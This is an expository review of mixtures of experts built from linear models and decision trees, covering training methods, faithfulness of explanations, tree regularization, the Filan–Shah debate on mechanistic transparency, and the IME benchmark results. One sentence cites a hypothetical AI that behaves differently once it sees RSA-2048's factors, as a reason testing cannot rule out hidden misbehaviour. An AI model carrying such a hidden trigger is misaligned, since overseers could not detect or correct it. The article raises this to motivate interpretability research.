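# Interpretable experts in modular models: linear models and decision trees as components of a mixture of experts

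## Experts, gates and what "interpretable" means

A mixture of experts is a machine-learning model that combines several smaller predictive models, the experts, by means of one further component, the gate. For each input the gate sets how much each expert contributes to the prediction. An expert can be any function that turns the input into a prediction: a neural network, a linear formula, a decision tree. If x stands for the input (a patient's measurements, say) and y for the prediction, the model computes

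y = Σⱼ gⱼ(x) fⱼ(x)

where fⱼ(x) is the output of expert j and gⱼ(x) is the weight it receives from the gate. The weights are never negative, and for each input they add up to one. Because they depend on x, an expert can dominate the prediction for some inputs and contribute nothing for others. Papers also call the gate a router, a gating function or an assignment module.

A mixture of experts appeals to people who need to understand a model's predictions, because the experts can be very simple. One linear formula is too crude for most real data, but several, each covering part of the data, can fit a complicated relationship. It is less clear whether the whole model is as readable as its parts, and that depends partly on what "readable" means.

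It also depends on how the gate spreads its weights. Under soft mixing, several experts have non-zero weight and the prediction blends their outputs. Under hard routing, one expert receives a weight of one and the others zero, so that expert alone makes the prediction.

### Two lines that make an absolute value

The graph of the absolute value function, |x|, is a V, so no straight line fits it well. Between −1 and 1, the best-fitting line is the flat line y = 0.5. Two linear experts, f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = −x, can reproduce the function exactly. The gate gives all the weight to f₁ when x is zero or positive, and to f₂ when x is negative. For x = −3, the gate selects f₂, which returns 3. A person can state the entire model in one sentence: if the number is negative, flip its sign, and otherwise leave it alone.

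If we replace the switch with a smooth gate, g₁(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2x)) and g₂(x) = 1 − g₁(x), little changes far from zero. For x = 3 the model outputs 2.99. But for x = 0.5 the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so the model outputs 0.23, less than half the right answer. At x = 1 the blended curve has a slope of about 1.18, although the experts have slopes of 1 and −1, because a small step in x changes the weights as well as the experts' outputs. So under soft mixing we can't treat an expert's coefficient as the effect of the input on the prediction.

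Replacing the 2 with a larger number sharpens the gate and restores the V. With zero, each expert gets half the weight everywhere, so the output is zero for every x.

### Origins and training

In 1991 Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, introduced a training procedure for systems of separate networks in which each network learns to handle a subset of the cases. Their concern was interference: when a single network has to learn several different subtasks, the adjustments for one disturb the others. Two earlier systems had already used a gate, but they compared the desired output with the blend of all the experts' outputs. Under that measure of error each expert has to cancel whatever the others leave over, and many experts end up active for each case. Jacobs and colleagues compared each expert's output with the desired output d separately, with the error

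E = Σⱼ gⱼ ‖d − fⱼ‖²

and then, because it worked better, with the variant −log Σⱼ gⱼ exp(−½‖d − fⱼ‖²), which early in training adapts the best-fitting expert fastest. The change matters for readability, though that was not its purpose. An expert that only corrects the others means nothing by itself, while an expert that has to produce the whole answer can stand alone.

They tested the method on four vowels from 75 speakers, using two acoustic frequencies as input and restricting each expert to a single straight decision line. Mixtures of 4 and 8 experts classified 90% of the test cases correctly, the same as conventional networks with 6 and 12 hidden units, and needed about half as many passes through the training data. Typically only two or three experts kept any weight, and the paper shows their decision lines on one chart. The task was a weak test of accuracy, because small shifts in the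 lines did not change which examples the models got wrong.

Jordan and Jacobs (1994), in *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, made both the gates and the experts generalized linear models. A generalized linear model computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through at most one fixed curve, such as the logistic curve that turns a score into a probability. The gates form a tree in which the top gate divides the weight between branches, lower gates divide it again, and the experts are the leaves. When the task is to predict a quantity, the experts are ordinary linear models.

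Jordan and Jacobs tested their model on a simulated robot arm, predicting four joint accelerations from twelve inputs (joint positions, velocities and torques). They measured error relative to always guessing the average, which scores 1. A single linear model had an error of 0.31, a standard decision tree 0.17, a hierarchy of 16 linear experts 0.10, and a neural network with about as many parameters 0.09. The network's figure leaves out five of its ten runs, which never reached a reasonable error, and Jordan and Jacobs advise caution about the small differences. Even so, linear experts had come close to a neural network on a strongly nonlinear problem by the early 1990s. Jordan and Jacobs kept the components simple for statistical stability and fast training.

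The training method in that paper was expectation-maximization (EM). If every training example were labelled with the expert responsible for it, training would only require fitting each expert to its own examples by ordinary regression and fitting the gate as a classifier that predicts the label. Those labels aren't available, so EM uses probabilities in their place and alternates between two steps.

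1. The expectation step computes, for each example, the probability hⱼ that expert j produced it: hⱼ = gⱼPⱼ(y) / Σₖ gₖPₖ(y), where Pⱼ(y) is the probability of the observed answer under expert j.
2. The maximization step refits every expert by a regression in which each example counts in proportion to hⱼ, and refits the gate so that its weights match the hⱼ as closely as possible.

No round can make the training data less probable under the model, but the process may converge to a local optimum.

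Fitting the absolute value function can take very few rounds. Take two training points, x = 2 and x = −2, both with the answer 2. Start with the experts 0.5x and −0.5x, a gate that weights them equally, and errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. At x = 2 the experts predict 1 and −1, so they miss by 1 and by 3, and the first expert's share of the point is h₁ = e^(−0.5)/(e^(−0.5) + e^(−4.5)), or 0.98. Refitting moves the slopes from ±0.5 to ±0.96 and turns the gate into 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), the smooth gate of the earlier example. A second round brings the slopes within 0.0001 of 1 and −1 and makes the gate almost three times as sharp. Jordan and Jacobs saw the same sharpening on the robot arm, where the probabilities at each gate began near 0.5 and ended at zero or one for most of the examples.

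Gradient descent, the other common method, changes all the coefficients together in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the error. For linear experts, the step for expert j is proportional to hⱼ(y − fⱼ)x and the step for the gate to (hⱼ − gⱼ)x, so gradient descent uses the same probabilities hⱼ as EM. EM, however, solves for the best coefficients in each round. On the robot arm, in versions that update after every example, the EM-based method took 2 passes through the data. Gradient descent on the same hierarchy took 104 and had a higher final error (0.15 against 0.12). Fruytier, Mokhtari and Sanghavi (2024), in *Learning Mixtures of Experts with EM*, also found EM faster and more accurate on synthetic and small real datasets.

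Theoretical guarantees for both methods hold only under certain conditions. The results of Fruytier and colleagues are local. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) analyses a gate and experts trained jointly by one gradient method, and assumes well-separated centres.

Gradient descent is useful because it can train any expert whose output varies smoothly with its parameters, including a neural network. A hard switch between experts is not smooth, so some mixtures combine the experts' outputs with weights during training, then use only one expert for each prediction. *Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (Ismail, Arik and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach.

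Later sparse mixtures, which run only a few experts for each input, aimed instead to increase a model's capacity (the range of functions it can represent). Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, placed a layer of up to thousands of experts inside a language model. Each expert was itself a neural network, with about a million parameters in one set of experiments. Because the model skips every expert whose weight is zero, its capacity can grow far faster than the amount of computation it needs. With 4 of 4,096 experts active at a time, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 24% lower than in models that used a similar amount of computation. Shazeer and colleagues noticed that experts specialised by syntax and meaning, but a person can't read a million-parameter network, whatever it specialises in.

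### Linear models, trees and soft trees

A linear model multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds the results to a constant. If a model predicts a flat's price as 50,000 plus 2,000 for every square metre minus 500 for every year of age, a person can see that one more square metre adds 2,000 to the predicted price, whatever the building's age. This effect describes the model and may be a poor guide to the world. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) gives the example of flu risk and vaccination, whose association can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

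Each internal node of a decision tree tests a condition, such as whether blood pressure exceeds 150, and the result determines the next node, until the path reaches a leaf that holds the prediction. A person can follow this path, and the test results along it are the complete reason for the prediction. However, a tree does not provide a single number for an input's effect, since blood pressure may be tested on one branch but not on another.

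A soft decision tree assigns a probability to each branch at a node, so gradient descent can train the whole tree at once. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) compute the probability of taking the right branch by applying the logistic function to a weighted sum of all the inputs. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path, and each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the possible answers. A soft tree is therefore a mixture of experts in which the path probabilities are the gate and the leaves are experts whose output does not depend on the input.

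Frosst and Hinton also had to choose between hard routing and soft mixing, since their tree could predict from the most probable leaf or average over all leaves. They chose the single leaf because, although averaging was slightly more accurate, explaining a prediction would then involve every node, or 255 nodes instead of 8 in a full tree of depth 8. On images of handwritten digits, their tree reached at most 94.45% accuracy when it learned from the labels alone, and 96.76% when it also learned from the predictions of a neural network that scored 99.21%. The test at each node is harder to read than in an ordinary tree, because it weighs all the pixels together.

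### Senses of "interpretable"

Linear models and decision trees are the usual examples of intrinsically interpretable models, which a person can read because of their form. The alternative is a post hoc explanation, which a separate method computes afterwards for a model that nobody can read directly. Examples include a heat map over the words of a text, or a sentence from a second model trained to justify the first model's outputs.

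An explanation of either kind can be convincing but wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. The paper describes a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with its help, but they would learn nothing about how the model works.

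Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be checked. They point to attention weights in language-processing networks, which researchers took for built-in explanations until later work cast doubt on them. Mixtures of experts need the same check. Under hard routing, the selected expert's formula is the calculation that produced the output, so it is a faithful explanation. Under soft mixing, the dominant expert's formula may not be faithful. In the smooth version of |x|, for example, the dominant expert gives 0.5 at x = 0.5, while the model gives 0.23.

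Lipton separates three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person, given the input and parameters, can work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, which rules out models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs. Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For a linear model, one can prove that training reaches a unique solution. A mixture of linear experts generally lacks this guarantee, because EM can stop at different solutions depending on where it starts.

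Lipton argues that neither linear models nor decision trees are inherently interpretable when judged by simulatability. A linear model with thousands of inputs or a very deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) adds that a person also can't work out a decision mentally if the model has a very large number of simple rules. Researchers therefore limit the complexity of these models. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of its trees.

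Both the whole model and the part used for each prediction have to be limited in size, though. Lipton notes that a tree can have far more nodes than any one prediction uses, so a person might be able to simulate each prediction without being able to take in the model. In the robot-arm hierarchy of Jordan and Jacobs, the 16 experts and 15 gates contain 1,027 coefficients, counting constants, and soft mixing uses all of them for every prediction. If one instead followed only the more probable branch at each gate, a prediction would need four gates and one expert, or 104 coefficients. Working through those with pencil and paper would take about an hour, and Lipton concedes that what counts as "reasonable" is subjective.

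## The argument from readable parts to a readable whole

A person can read any one of the 16 linear experts in the robot-arm hierarchy of Jordan and Jacobs, but few people would claim to understand all 1,027 of its coefficients. Getting from readable experts to a readable model takes several further assumptions. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. The problem divides into regions, and within each region a simple model predicts well enough.
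2. A person can read each expert.
3. A person can read the gate.
4. There are few enough experts for people to read them all.
5. The inputs mean something to a person.

Therefore the whole model is transparent: people can work out how it will treat any input, including one that nobody has tried.

Only premise 1 concerns how well the model predicts. A mixture of two short formulas that predicts badly could satisfy the other four premises and be transparent, but nobody would want to use it. Premise 1 is also in tension with premise 4. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so simple models almost always suffice if the number of experts is unlimited. The argument therefore needs regions that are both few and internally simple. It also assumes hard routing, since under soft mixing a reader would have to follow the blend as well as the experts.

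### Do simple rules suffice?

In 2020, Daniel Filan, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), argued for systems that people can understand in this way. He wants developers to find out, before they deploy a system, whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try to. He says testing can't settle this, because developers can't simulate every situation the system will meet. For example, a system might behave differently once it sees the factors of RSA-2048, and no test could include those factors because the number is so large that nobody had factored it.

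Filan calls his goal mechanistic transparency. He accepted a commenter's account of it as understanding a program's internal structure and how it behaves on arbitrary inputs. The commenter's examples included a small decision tree and the sorting algorithm quicksort, but the commenter listed a large decision tree among things that can explain a particular answer without being transparent as a whole. Filan agreed about the large tree, depending on its size.

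He hoped that developers could train neural networks towards this property at little cost in accuracy, and one piece of evidence he cited was tree regularization, the method that Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, introduced. Regularization means adding a penalty to the training objective so that training favours one kind of solution. Here the penalty grows with the length of the decision tree that it takes to imitate the network. Training minimizes

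Σ loss(y, ŷ(x, W)) + λ Ω(W)

where W stands for the network's parameters, ŷ(x, W) for its prediction and λ for the strength of the penalty. To compute Ω(W), one

1. runs the network on the training inputs and records its yes-or-no predictions,
2. fits an ordinary decision tree to those predictions (and not to the true answers), and
3. counts the tests that each input passes through in the tree, and takes the average.

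Gradient descent can't work through step 2 because the fitted tree changes in jumps. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, small network to estimate the average from W, and used the gradient of that estimate.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the method seemed to work only on simple tasks. He cited the task most typical of neural networks, detecting stop phonemes (sounds such as "b" and "g", made by blocking the flow of air) in recorded speech. He wrote that the neural network's AUC on this task was about 0.95 and the decision tree's was about 0.75. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

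The paper's results for this task are more mixed than Shah's two numbers. For the networks, the last column shows the number of tests in the imitating tree.

| Model | AUC | Average tests per prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network without the penalty | 0.962 | 69 |
| Decision tree fitted directly to the data | 0.867 | 59 |
| Network with penalty strength 500 | 0.900 | 28 |
| Network with penalty strength 700 | 0.863 | 25 |
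| Network with penalty strength 800 | 0.747 | 23 |
| Network with penalty strength 1,000 | 0.708 | 17 |

An ordinary decision tree did much better than 0.75, but it needed an average of 59 tests per prediction. Wu and colleagues describe trees with paths of up to 25 tests as small enough to work through by hand. At about that length, the network's AUC had fallen by 0.10, and a slightly stronger penalty lowered it to Shah's figure. So Shah was right about trees that are short enough to read. The table may overstate how well such trees perform, because the scores in the penalized rows belong to the networks. On this task, the imitating tree gave the same answer as its network for 85% of the test examples, so the tree only approximates the network.

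The loss was smaller on a medical task. For predicting whether a patient with sepsis would need mechanical ventilation, the AUC fell from 0.878 to 0.834 when the penalty had shortened the trees to an average of fewer than ten tests per outcome. Roughly halving the trees' length again lowered the AUC to 0.675.

Filan conceded that the method doesn't work that well, but the paper was the first in its line of work and he thought it might show what was possible. He had also cited another paper's argument that many different models often perform about equally well, and concluded that a readable one can be found among them. Shah compared this to arguing that there must be short NBA players because there are many NBA players. Filan agreed that the inference isn't valid, but noted that Muggsy Bogues, who is 1.60 metres tall, played in the NBA until 2001.

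Both were discussing a single tree for the whole task, which is stricter than premise 1 requires. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) divided the inputs into regions beforehand and fitted a separate tree to imitate the network in each. It penalized only the most complex regions, because a penalty on the sum of the path lengths could reduce a region to a single constant answer. In an artificial problem made of five adjoining rectangles, with 250 partly mislabelled training points, the single-tree penalty gave 84.5% accuracy with 6.3 tests per prediction, and the regional penalty gave 93.1% with 8.2. Without regularization, the network reached 83.0%, and imitating it took 17.9 tests per prediction.

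That comparison favours the regional method, since the problem had five regions and the training procedure was given their locations. Four public datasets, on bank marketing, telescope signals, incomes and wine, make a fairer test because their regions came from automatic clustering into five groups. The regional penalty again gave the best predictions among short trees. At the penalty's strongest settings, however, the network did about as well as a separate ordinary tree for each region, which is a mixture of tree experts with hard routing. These datasets have between 11 and 17 inputs each, so the results are weak evidence about speech or images.

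Some evidence supports dividing up even the phoneme task. The 2017 paper also tested a hidden Markov model, which estimates the probability that the speech is in each of a fixed number of states at each moment of a recording, and predicts from those probabilities alone. In effect, its experts are constants and the state probabilities are the gate. With 50 states it scored 0.919, well above any of the short trees. But a tree needed 64 tests on average to imitate it, so working out the state had become the difficult part.

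Premise 1 would be false for a task if readable experts performed much worse than an unconstrained model under every division into few enough regions to read. The phoneme results show such a gap for one short tree, but they don't settle whether a mixture would have one too.

### Reading the experts, the gate and the inputs

The best reason to think people can read each expert is that its form limits what it can do. A tree with three levels of tests has at most seven tests and eight answers, so every input gets one of those answers. No amount of testing could give such a guarantee for a large network.

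The premise fails if people who have studied an expert still mispredict its output. Nathan Helm-Burger, a machine-learning engineer, suggests a practical check in *Neural net / decision tree hybrids*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. The tester rebuilds a module from their own understanding of it, replaces the original with the copy, and sees whether the whole system can return to a similar level of performance after more training. The extra training weakens the check because it could repair a copy based on a misunderstanding.

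The premise that each part is readable is strongest for the gate when its regions are categories people already use. For sepsis patients, Wu and colleagues tried three bands of a standard organ-failure score, and also the five types of intensive-care unit. An intensive-care physician who examined the resulting trees said the regions helped him connect the model to his own categories of patients. The automatic clusters in the public datasets are harder to understand, because an example's cluster depends on its distance from five centres across all its inputs. If someone who knows every expert still can't tell which one will handle a new case, the gate isn't readable, and all the complexity missing from the experts may be in the gate.

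The same group's work also shows why the inputs matter. A sepsis specialist found the 2017 study's tree for ventilation sensible because it tested breathing rate and levels of oxygen and carbon dioxide. The tree for deaths in hospital surprised him, and he could object to its rule only because he knew what the inputs meant. It predicted high mortality for some young patients with no organ failure and low mortality for some who had it, which led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data.

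The phoneme inputs, by contrast, are 26 coefficients that summarize the spectrum of the sound. A person can follow a test on one of them without any idea whether the test is reasonable. Cases like this falsify premise 5 even though the arithmetic is easy. Wu and colleagues left inputs with no meaning of their own, such as image pixels, to future work.

Modules deep inside a network have the same problem, because their inputs are the outputs of other modules. Filan proposed starting at the data, since specialists understand the original inputs. Once they understand the first modules, they also know what those modules' outputs mean and can move on to the next ones. Shah objected that every simplified description leaves something out, and that a stack of such descriptions can hide a serious problem. Filan replied that one could train each module to fit its description more closely. He hoped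 that if this were done separately for each module, the remaining errors would be unrelated and would lower performance rather than cause a catastrophe. Shah suspected that no good description is free of gaps, in which case forcing a module to match one would not work very well.

### Half a million modules

Helm-Burger's main proposal is to break large networks into modules that people can audit one at a time. He cites sparse mixtures of experts like that of Shazeer and colleagues as a step in this direction, but wants to divide networks much further, beyond the point where division improves performance to where it slightly reduces it. He calls this loss an "interpretability tax", and thinks that even a company focused on short-term profit might accept a small one in exchange for lower risk. He also wants to restrict the information that modules exchange, so that people can read the messages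 between them.

His estimate of the number of modules starts from a hypothetical future model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, a figure he takes from a draft report on AI timelines by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He reckons that people can currently understand a piece of about 50,000 parameters, and could manage 500,000 after a couple of years of progress. Then

3 × 10¹⁴ / 5 × 10⁵ = 6 × 10⁸

so the model would make 600 million pieces. Helm-Burger accepts that this is far too many to analyse. He therefore supposes that other techniques first shrink the model until it has as many modules as each module has parameters. That gives 500,000 modules of 500,000 parameters, or 2.5 × 10¹¹ in total, which he rounds to 3 × 10¹¹. The shrinking has to remove all but about a thousandth of the parameters, and he finds that plausible.

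Even if it works, people would still have 500,000 modules to read. At one working day per module and 250 working days a year, that would take 2,000 person-years. Helm-Burger's modules are also still neural networks, which he describes as smaller black boxes, and a day is very little time to understand one of that size. The 50,000-parameter baseline is weakly supported too, because it comes from a newsletter's summary of a project in which researchers rebuilt part of an image classifier by hand, and he notes that he hadn't read the original work. If 50,000 parameters is the real limit, the same shrunken model would have five million modules.

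Auditing one prediction would take far less work. In a balanced binary tree of 500,000 modules, an input passes through about 19 of them, so reading them at the same speed would take about 19 days. This could help someone who wants to know why a particular decision went wrong, but it wouldn't serve Filan's purpose of ruling out bad behaviour on future inputs.

Dividing a model into modules may still be useful before anyone has read them all. Helm-Burger points out that developers could delete a faulty branch, or retrain it on only the data that reaches it. He had few results at that stage. He had adapted the code of one tree-shaped network to simple tabular data, and planned to try the idea on GPT-2, a small language model.

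Shah's other objection to Filan also concerned the premise that people can read all the parts. In the best case, he argued, a network divides neatly into modules and the cost of reading it grows in proportion to its size, so reading stays as expensive relative to training as it is now. He estimated that training an image classifier cost about $50, while researchers had spent around ten person-years trying to understand one. At $250,000 per person-year, that is $2.5 million, or 50,000 times as much. He thought even a factor of 100 would be prohibitive. He also expected the cost of reading to grow faster than the network, because people may not be able to recognize the modules even when they exist.

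Filan agreed that a factor of 100 was probably too much. But he thought the early work on image classifiers overstated the cost, since researchers had learned from it what to look for. He also argued that training costs grow faster than the size of the network. Published scaling laws for language models at the time put the error, when only computation C limits it, in proportion to C^(−0.05), and in proportion to N^(−0.08) when only the number of parameters N does. Setting the two equal gives

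C ∝ N^(0.08/0.05) = N^1.6

If reading costs grow only in proportion to N, they shrink relative to training costs as networks grow. Filan warned that equating the two laws might not be justified, though Shah called the result a reasonable estimate. Applied to Shah's figures, this estimate means that a network a thousand times larger would cost about 800 times as much to read as to train, instead of 50,000 times, though reading it would still cost $2.5 billion.

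Whether premise 4 holds therefore depends mostly on budget. The best reason to believe it is that many people can share the reading. Shah remarked that nobody understands a laptop down to its gates, and Filan replied that nobody has to, as long as the company's staff together understand the subsystems and how they combine. A few specialists could read a small model, such as the 2019 study's model of HIV treatment, which needs 60 trees for 15 outcomes and four regions. The premise fails when reading all the experts a task requires would take more time than anybody will pay for.

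### Building from parts and looking for parts

Much research on understanding neural networks starts with a trained network. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, mechanistic interpretability aims to specify a network's computation completely, possibly in a form as explicit as pseudocode. A recent example is attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's parameters to look for a short description of its mechanisms. Filan (2025) interviews one of the researchers behind the method in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*.

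Researchers who look for interpretable parts in a trained network lose no accuracy, because they leave the network unchanged. But they have to show that the network uses the parts they describe and that nothing important is missing. In a mixture of simple experts, the designer chooses the parts, and the written formula is the computation the model performs. However, restricting the experts to simple models during training may lower accuracy.

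Tree regularization falls in between because it changes the training, but the result is still a neural network that a tree only approximates. Helm-Burger describes two approaches. The first also falls in between, since it replaces the last layer of a trained network with a decision tree and leaves the rest as a black box. The second organizes the entire model as a tree.

Shah made a similar distinction in his discussion with Filan. Developers could build small modules, understand each one, and assemble larger systems from them, as laptop makers do. He expected this to be uncompetitive, because developing modules one at a time loses the advantages of training the whole system together. Alternatively, developers could train everything together, with a penalty that encourages modules, and then try to understand the result. Shah compared this to studying a laptop that had fallen from the sky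 before anyone had built one. As a compromise, he suggested training a moderately capable system as a whole, working out what its modules do, and using them to train a more capable one.

A mixture of linear or tree experts combines features of both plans. Its designer chooses the form of every expert in advance, but training sets the coefficients and the region boundaries together, so someone still has to work out what each expert does.

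## Linear experts: what the studies found

Ismail and colleagues ran the most detailed test of linear experts on tabular data and time series. They tried their Interpretable Mixture of Experts (IME) on 15 datasets and concluded that it predicts about as well as neural networks, and better on most datasets. Their results support a narrower conclusion. On store sales, linear experts predicted nearly as well as a neural network only when the gate was also a neural network. On the forecasting datasets where linear experts beat neural networks, a single linear formula usually beat the neural networks too.

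### How IME works

IME predicts by hard routing. If the gate is linear, a person can read the whole model as a list of conditions and formulas. If the gate is a neural network, only the formulas are readable. (Ismail and colleagues also built versions in which one of the experts is a neural network.)

When the data are in time order, the gate receives the experts' recent errors along with the inputs. Conditions rarely change much from one hour to the next, so an expert that has just predicted well will probably do so again. The errors all come from before the forecast, so they can't reveal the value being predicted.

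During training the gate also makes a prediction of its own, which IME discards afterwards. Training minimizes

L = L_pred + β L_util + γ L_div + δ L_smooth + λ L_gate

where the Greek letters set the strength of each penalty.

Apart from a constant, L_pred is the error measure that Jacobs and colleagues settled on, which keeps the experts from merely correcting one another.

L_util is a penalty that discourages the gate from neglecting experts. A gate tends to favour the few experts that start well. Those experts then learn faster, the gate favours them even more, and the others never become useful. The penalty is the average over experts of e^(−kUᵢ) − e^(−k), where Uᵢ is the average weight that expert i receives and k is 1 in all the experiments. Ismail and colleagues wanted the gate to use every expert, but not necessarily equally, whereas the penalty of Shazeer and colleagues forces equal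 shares. Their formula still favours equal shares, but only weakly. With two experts, the penalty is 0.239 for an even split, 0.266 for a split of 80 to 20, and 0.316 if one expert gets all the weight.

L_div is meant to keep the experts from becoming copies of each other, which would leave the gate nothing to choose between. It favors experts whose outputs stay similar when random noise changes the inputs and differ from the outputs of other experts. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two lists of outputs. If each list has only one number, the cosine can only be 1 or −1, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. This fits the results of Ismail and colleagues, who set γ to zero in every store-sales model, where the output is one number, and saw more benefit when experts forecast many time steps at once. On one such dataset, the term lowered the error from 0.055 to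 0.047 at the longest forecast range.

L_smooth penalizes changes in the gate's weights between consecutive time steps, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). Without this penalty, the gate may switch back and forth between experts on nearly identical inputs, and a person would struggle to see why.

L_gate is the squared error of the gate's own prediction. In a neural gate, that prediction and the expert weights share all layers except the last. The term therefore pushes the gate to learn features that matter for the answer, and should keep it from dividing the data based on irrelevant features.

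Training has two stages. The first uses gradient descent to adjust the experts and the gate together on the full objective until they converge, with separate learning rates because they may learn at different speeds. The second freezes the experts and trains only the gate, on L_pred alone, so that the gate can learn which expert is best for each input without the experts changing at the same time.

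### Store sales

The Rossmann dataset records daily sales at 1,115 shops. Its 30 inputs include the day of the week, promotions, the distance to the nearest competitor and the number of customers that day. Ismail and colleagues measured the root-mean-square error, which is in the same units as the sales and gives large errors more weight.

| Model | Error |
| --- | --- |
| One linear model | 1,499 |
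| 20 linear experts, linear gate | 1,299 |
| 20 linear experts, neural gate | 671 |
| One soft decision tree | 1,181 |
| 20 soft-tree experts, linear gate | 821 |
| 20 soft-tree experts, neural gate | 548 |
| Neural network | 458 |

The linear experts closed about a fifth of the gap in error between one linear model and the neural network when the gate was linear, and about four fifths when it was neural. The experts have the same form in both cases, so most of the improvement depends on a gate that is not interpretable. The fully interpretable version, with a linear gate, had almost three times the network's error, and a single soft tree did better. Three popular methods that add up many decision trees had errors from 491 to 568, and soft-tree experts with a neural gate did about as well.

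Even the readable version has 1,640 coefficients, compared with 1,027 in the robot-arm hierarchy of Jordan and Jacobs. The twenty linear experts, with 30 inputs each, have 620 coefficients, counting constants. The linear gate has 1,020 because it also takes 20 past errors as inputs. Some of the coefficients have no sensible interpretation. For example, one input is the shop's identification number, an arbitrary label, and each linear expert multiplies it by a coefficient as if shop 800 had twice as much of something as shop 400.

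To see which parts of the design matter, Ismail and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Version | Error with linear gate | Error with neural gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete IME | 1,299 | 671 |
| Without L_util | 1,370 | 711 |
| Without L_smooth | 1,482 | 844 |
| Without L_gate | 1,343 | 702 |
| Without past errors | 1,339 | 745 |
| Without the second training stage | 1,316 | 760 |

The paper gives a spread of about ±97 for the complete model with a linear gate and ±94 with a neural gate. Only removing the smoothness term changes the error by clearly more than that. Every removal raised the error, which suggests that the other parts help a little. But all the comparisons in a column share one baseline, and a baseline error that was low by chance would produce the same pattern.

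Mixing doesn't guarantee an improvement. When Ismail and colleagues trained linear experts with the sparse gating of Shazeer and colleagues, the error was 1,575, and with a later variant called Switch it was 2,840, both worse than a single linear model. These methods were designed for layers inside large networks, so their poor results here aren't very surprising, but they do mean that a mixture's error depends on how it is trained as well as on what it can represent.

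The error kept falling until there were about 40 linear experts or 20 soft trees, and then rose slightly as some experts fell out of use. So the most accurate linear mixture is twice the size of the one in the table, and with a linear gate it would have 4,080 coefficients. Accuracy here conflicts with keeping the number of experts small enough to read, and Ismail and colleagues note that a user may prefer fewer experts for this reason.

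### Four smaller tables

IME's results look better on four other tabular datasets, where it uses a linear gate and only two or three experts. The first three rows give AUC, where higher is better, and the last gives root-mean-square error, where lower is better. XGBoost is one of the methods that add up many trees.

| Task | One linear or logistic model | IME | Neural network | XGBoost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
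| Customers leaving a telecom company | 0.849 | 0.860 | 0.851 | 0.828 |
| Malignant breast tissue | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.992 |
| Credit card fraud | 0.975 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| Credit scores | 4.344 | 3.370 | 3.324 | 3.345 |

Ismail and colleagues write that IME outperforms the other models on the classification tasks and comes second on credit scores. In their reported results, however, XGBoost is slightly ahead on fraud, and IME is third on credit scores. They took the competing models' results from earlier publications instead of rerunning them, so small differences could come from a different split of the data, for instance on the breast-tissue test set, which has only about 114 cases.

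On the three classification tasks, a mixture could gain little because a single logistic regression (a linear model whose output is a probability) comes within 0.011 of IME. The gain on credit scores is large, but the experts in that model are soft trees. The fraud model has linear experts, but its 28 inputs come from principal component analysis, which blends the original transaction details into anonymous numbers, so they have the same problem as the phoneme inputs.

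### Forecasting: the gain from being linear and the gain from mixing

The claim that IME beats neural networks rests mostly on forecasting. Ismail and colleagues forecast electricity consumption, climate, and oil temperature in electrical transformers 24, 48 or 168 time steps ahead. They compared ten linear experts with four neural networks: a recurrent network (LSTM), a convolutional network (TCN), a Transformer (the design behind language models) and Informer, a Transformer adapted to long forecasts. They also included a single linear regression, which helps show where the advantage comes from.

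IME with a linear gate had a lower error than all four networks in 22 of the 27 combinations of dataset and forecasting range. The single linear regression also did so in 18 of those 22, and in none of the other five. In the four combinations where only IME did so, its error was at most 0.008 lower than the best network's. When the task was to forecast oil temperature 24 hours ahead from its own history, the best network had a mean squared error of 0.075, the linear regression 0.034, and IME, which used ten linear formulas, 0.027. Replacing the network with a single formula therefore accounted for 0.041 of the total reduction of 0.048.

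IME had a lower error than the single regression in 24 of the 27 combinations. The median reduction across all 27 was about 7%, and the largest was about a third. Some of this improvement may come from the past errors, which IME's gate received as input and the single regression did not. To check whether past errors explain IME's lead over the networks, Ismail and colleagues gave the networks the same information on one dataset. The best networks then had errors of 0.015, 0.027 and 0.113 at the three ranges, compared with 0.012, 0.021 and 0.047 for IME. But the single regression, which had no past errors as input, had errors of 0.011, 0.020 and 0.049.

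A linear gate did as well as a neural one on these datasets, though not on store sales. With a linear gate, the whole model is readable in principle, but it has many coefficients. Each linear expert for electricity takes 336 hourly values and produces 24 hourly forecasts, which requires 8,088 coefficients, counting constants. Ten such experts have about 81,000.

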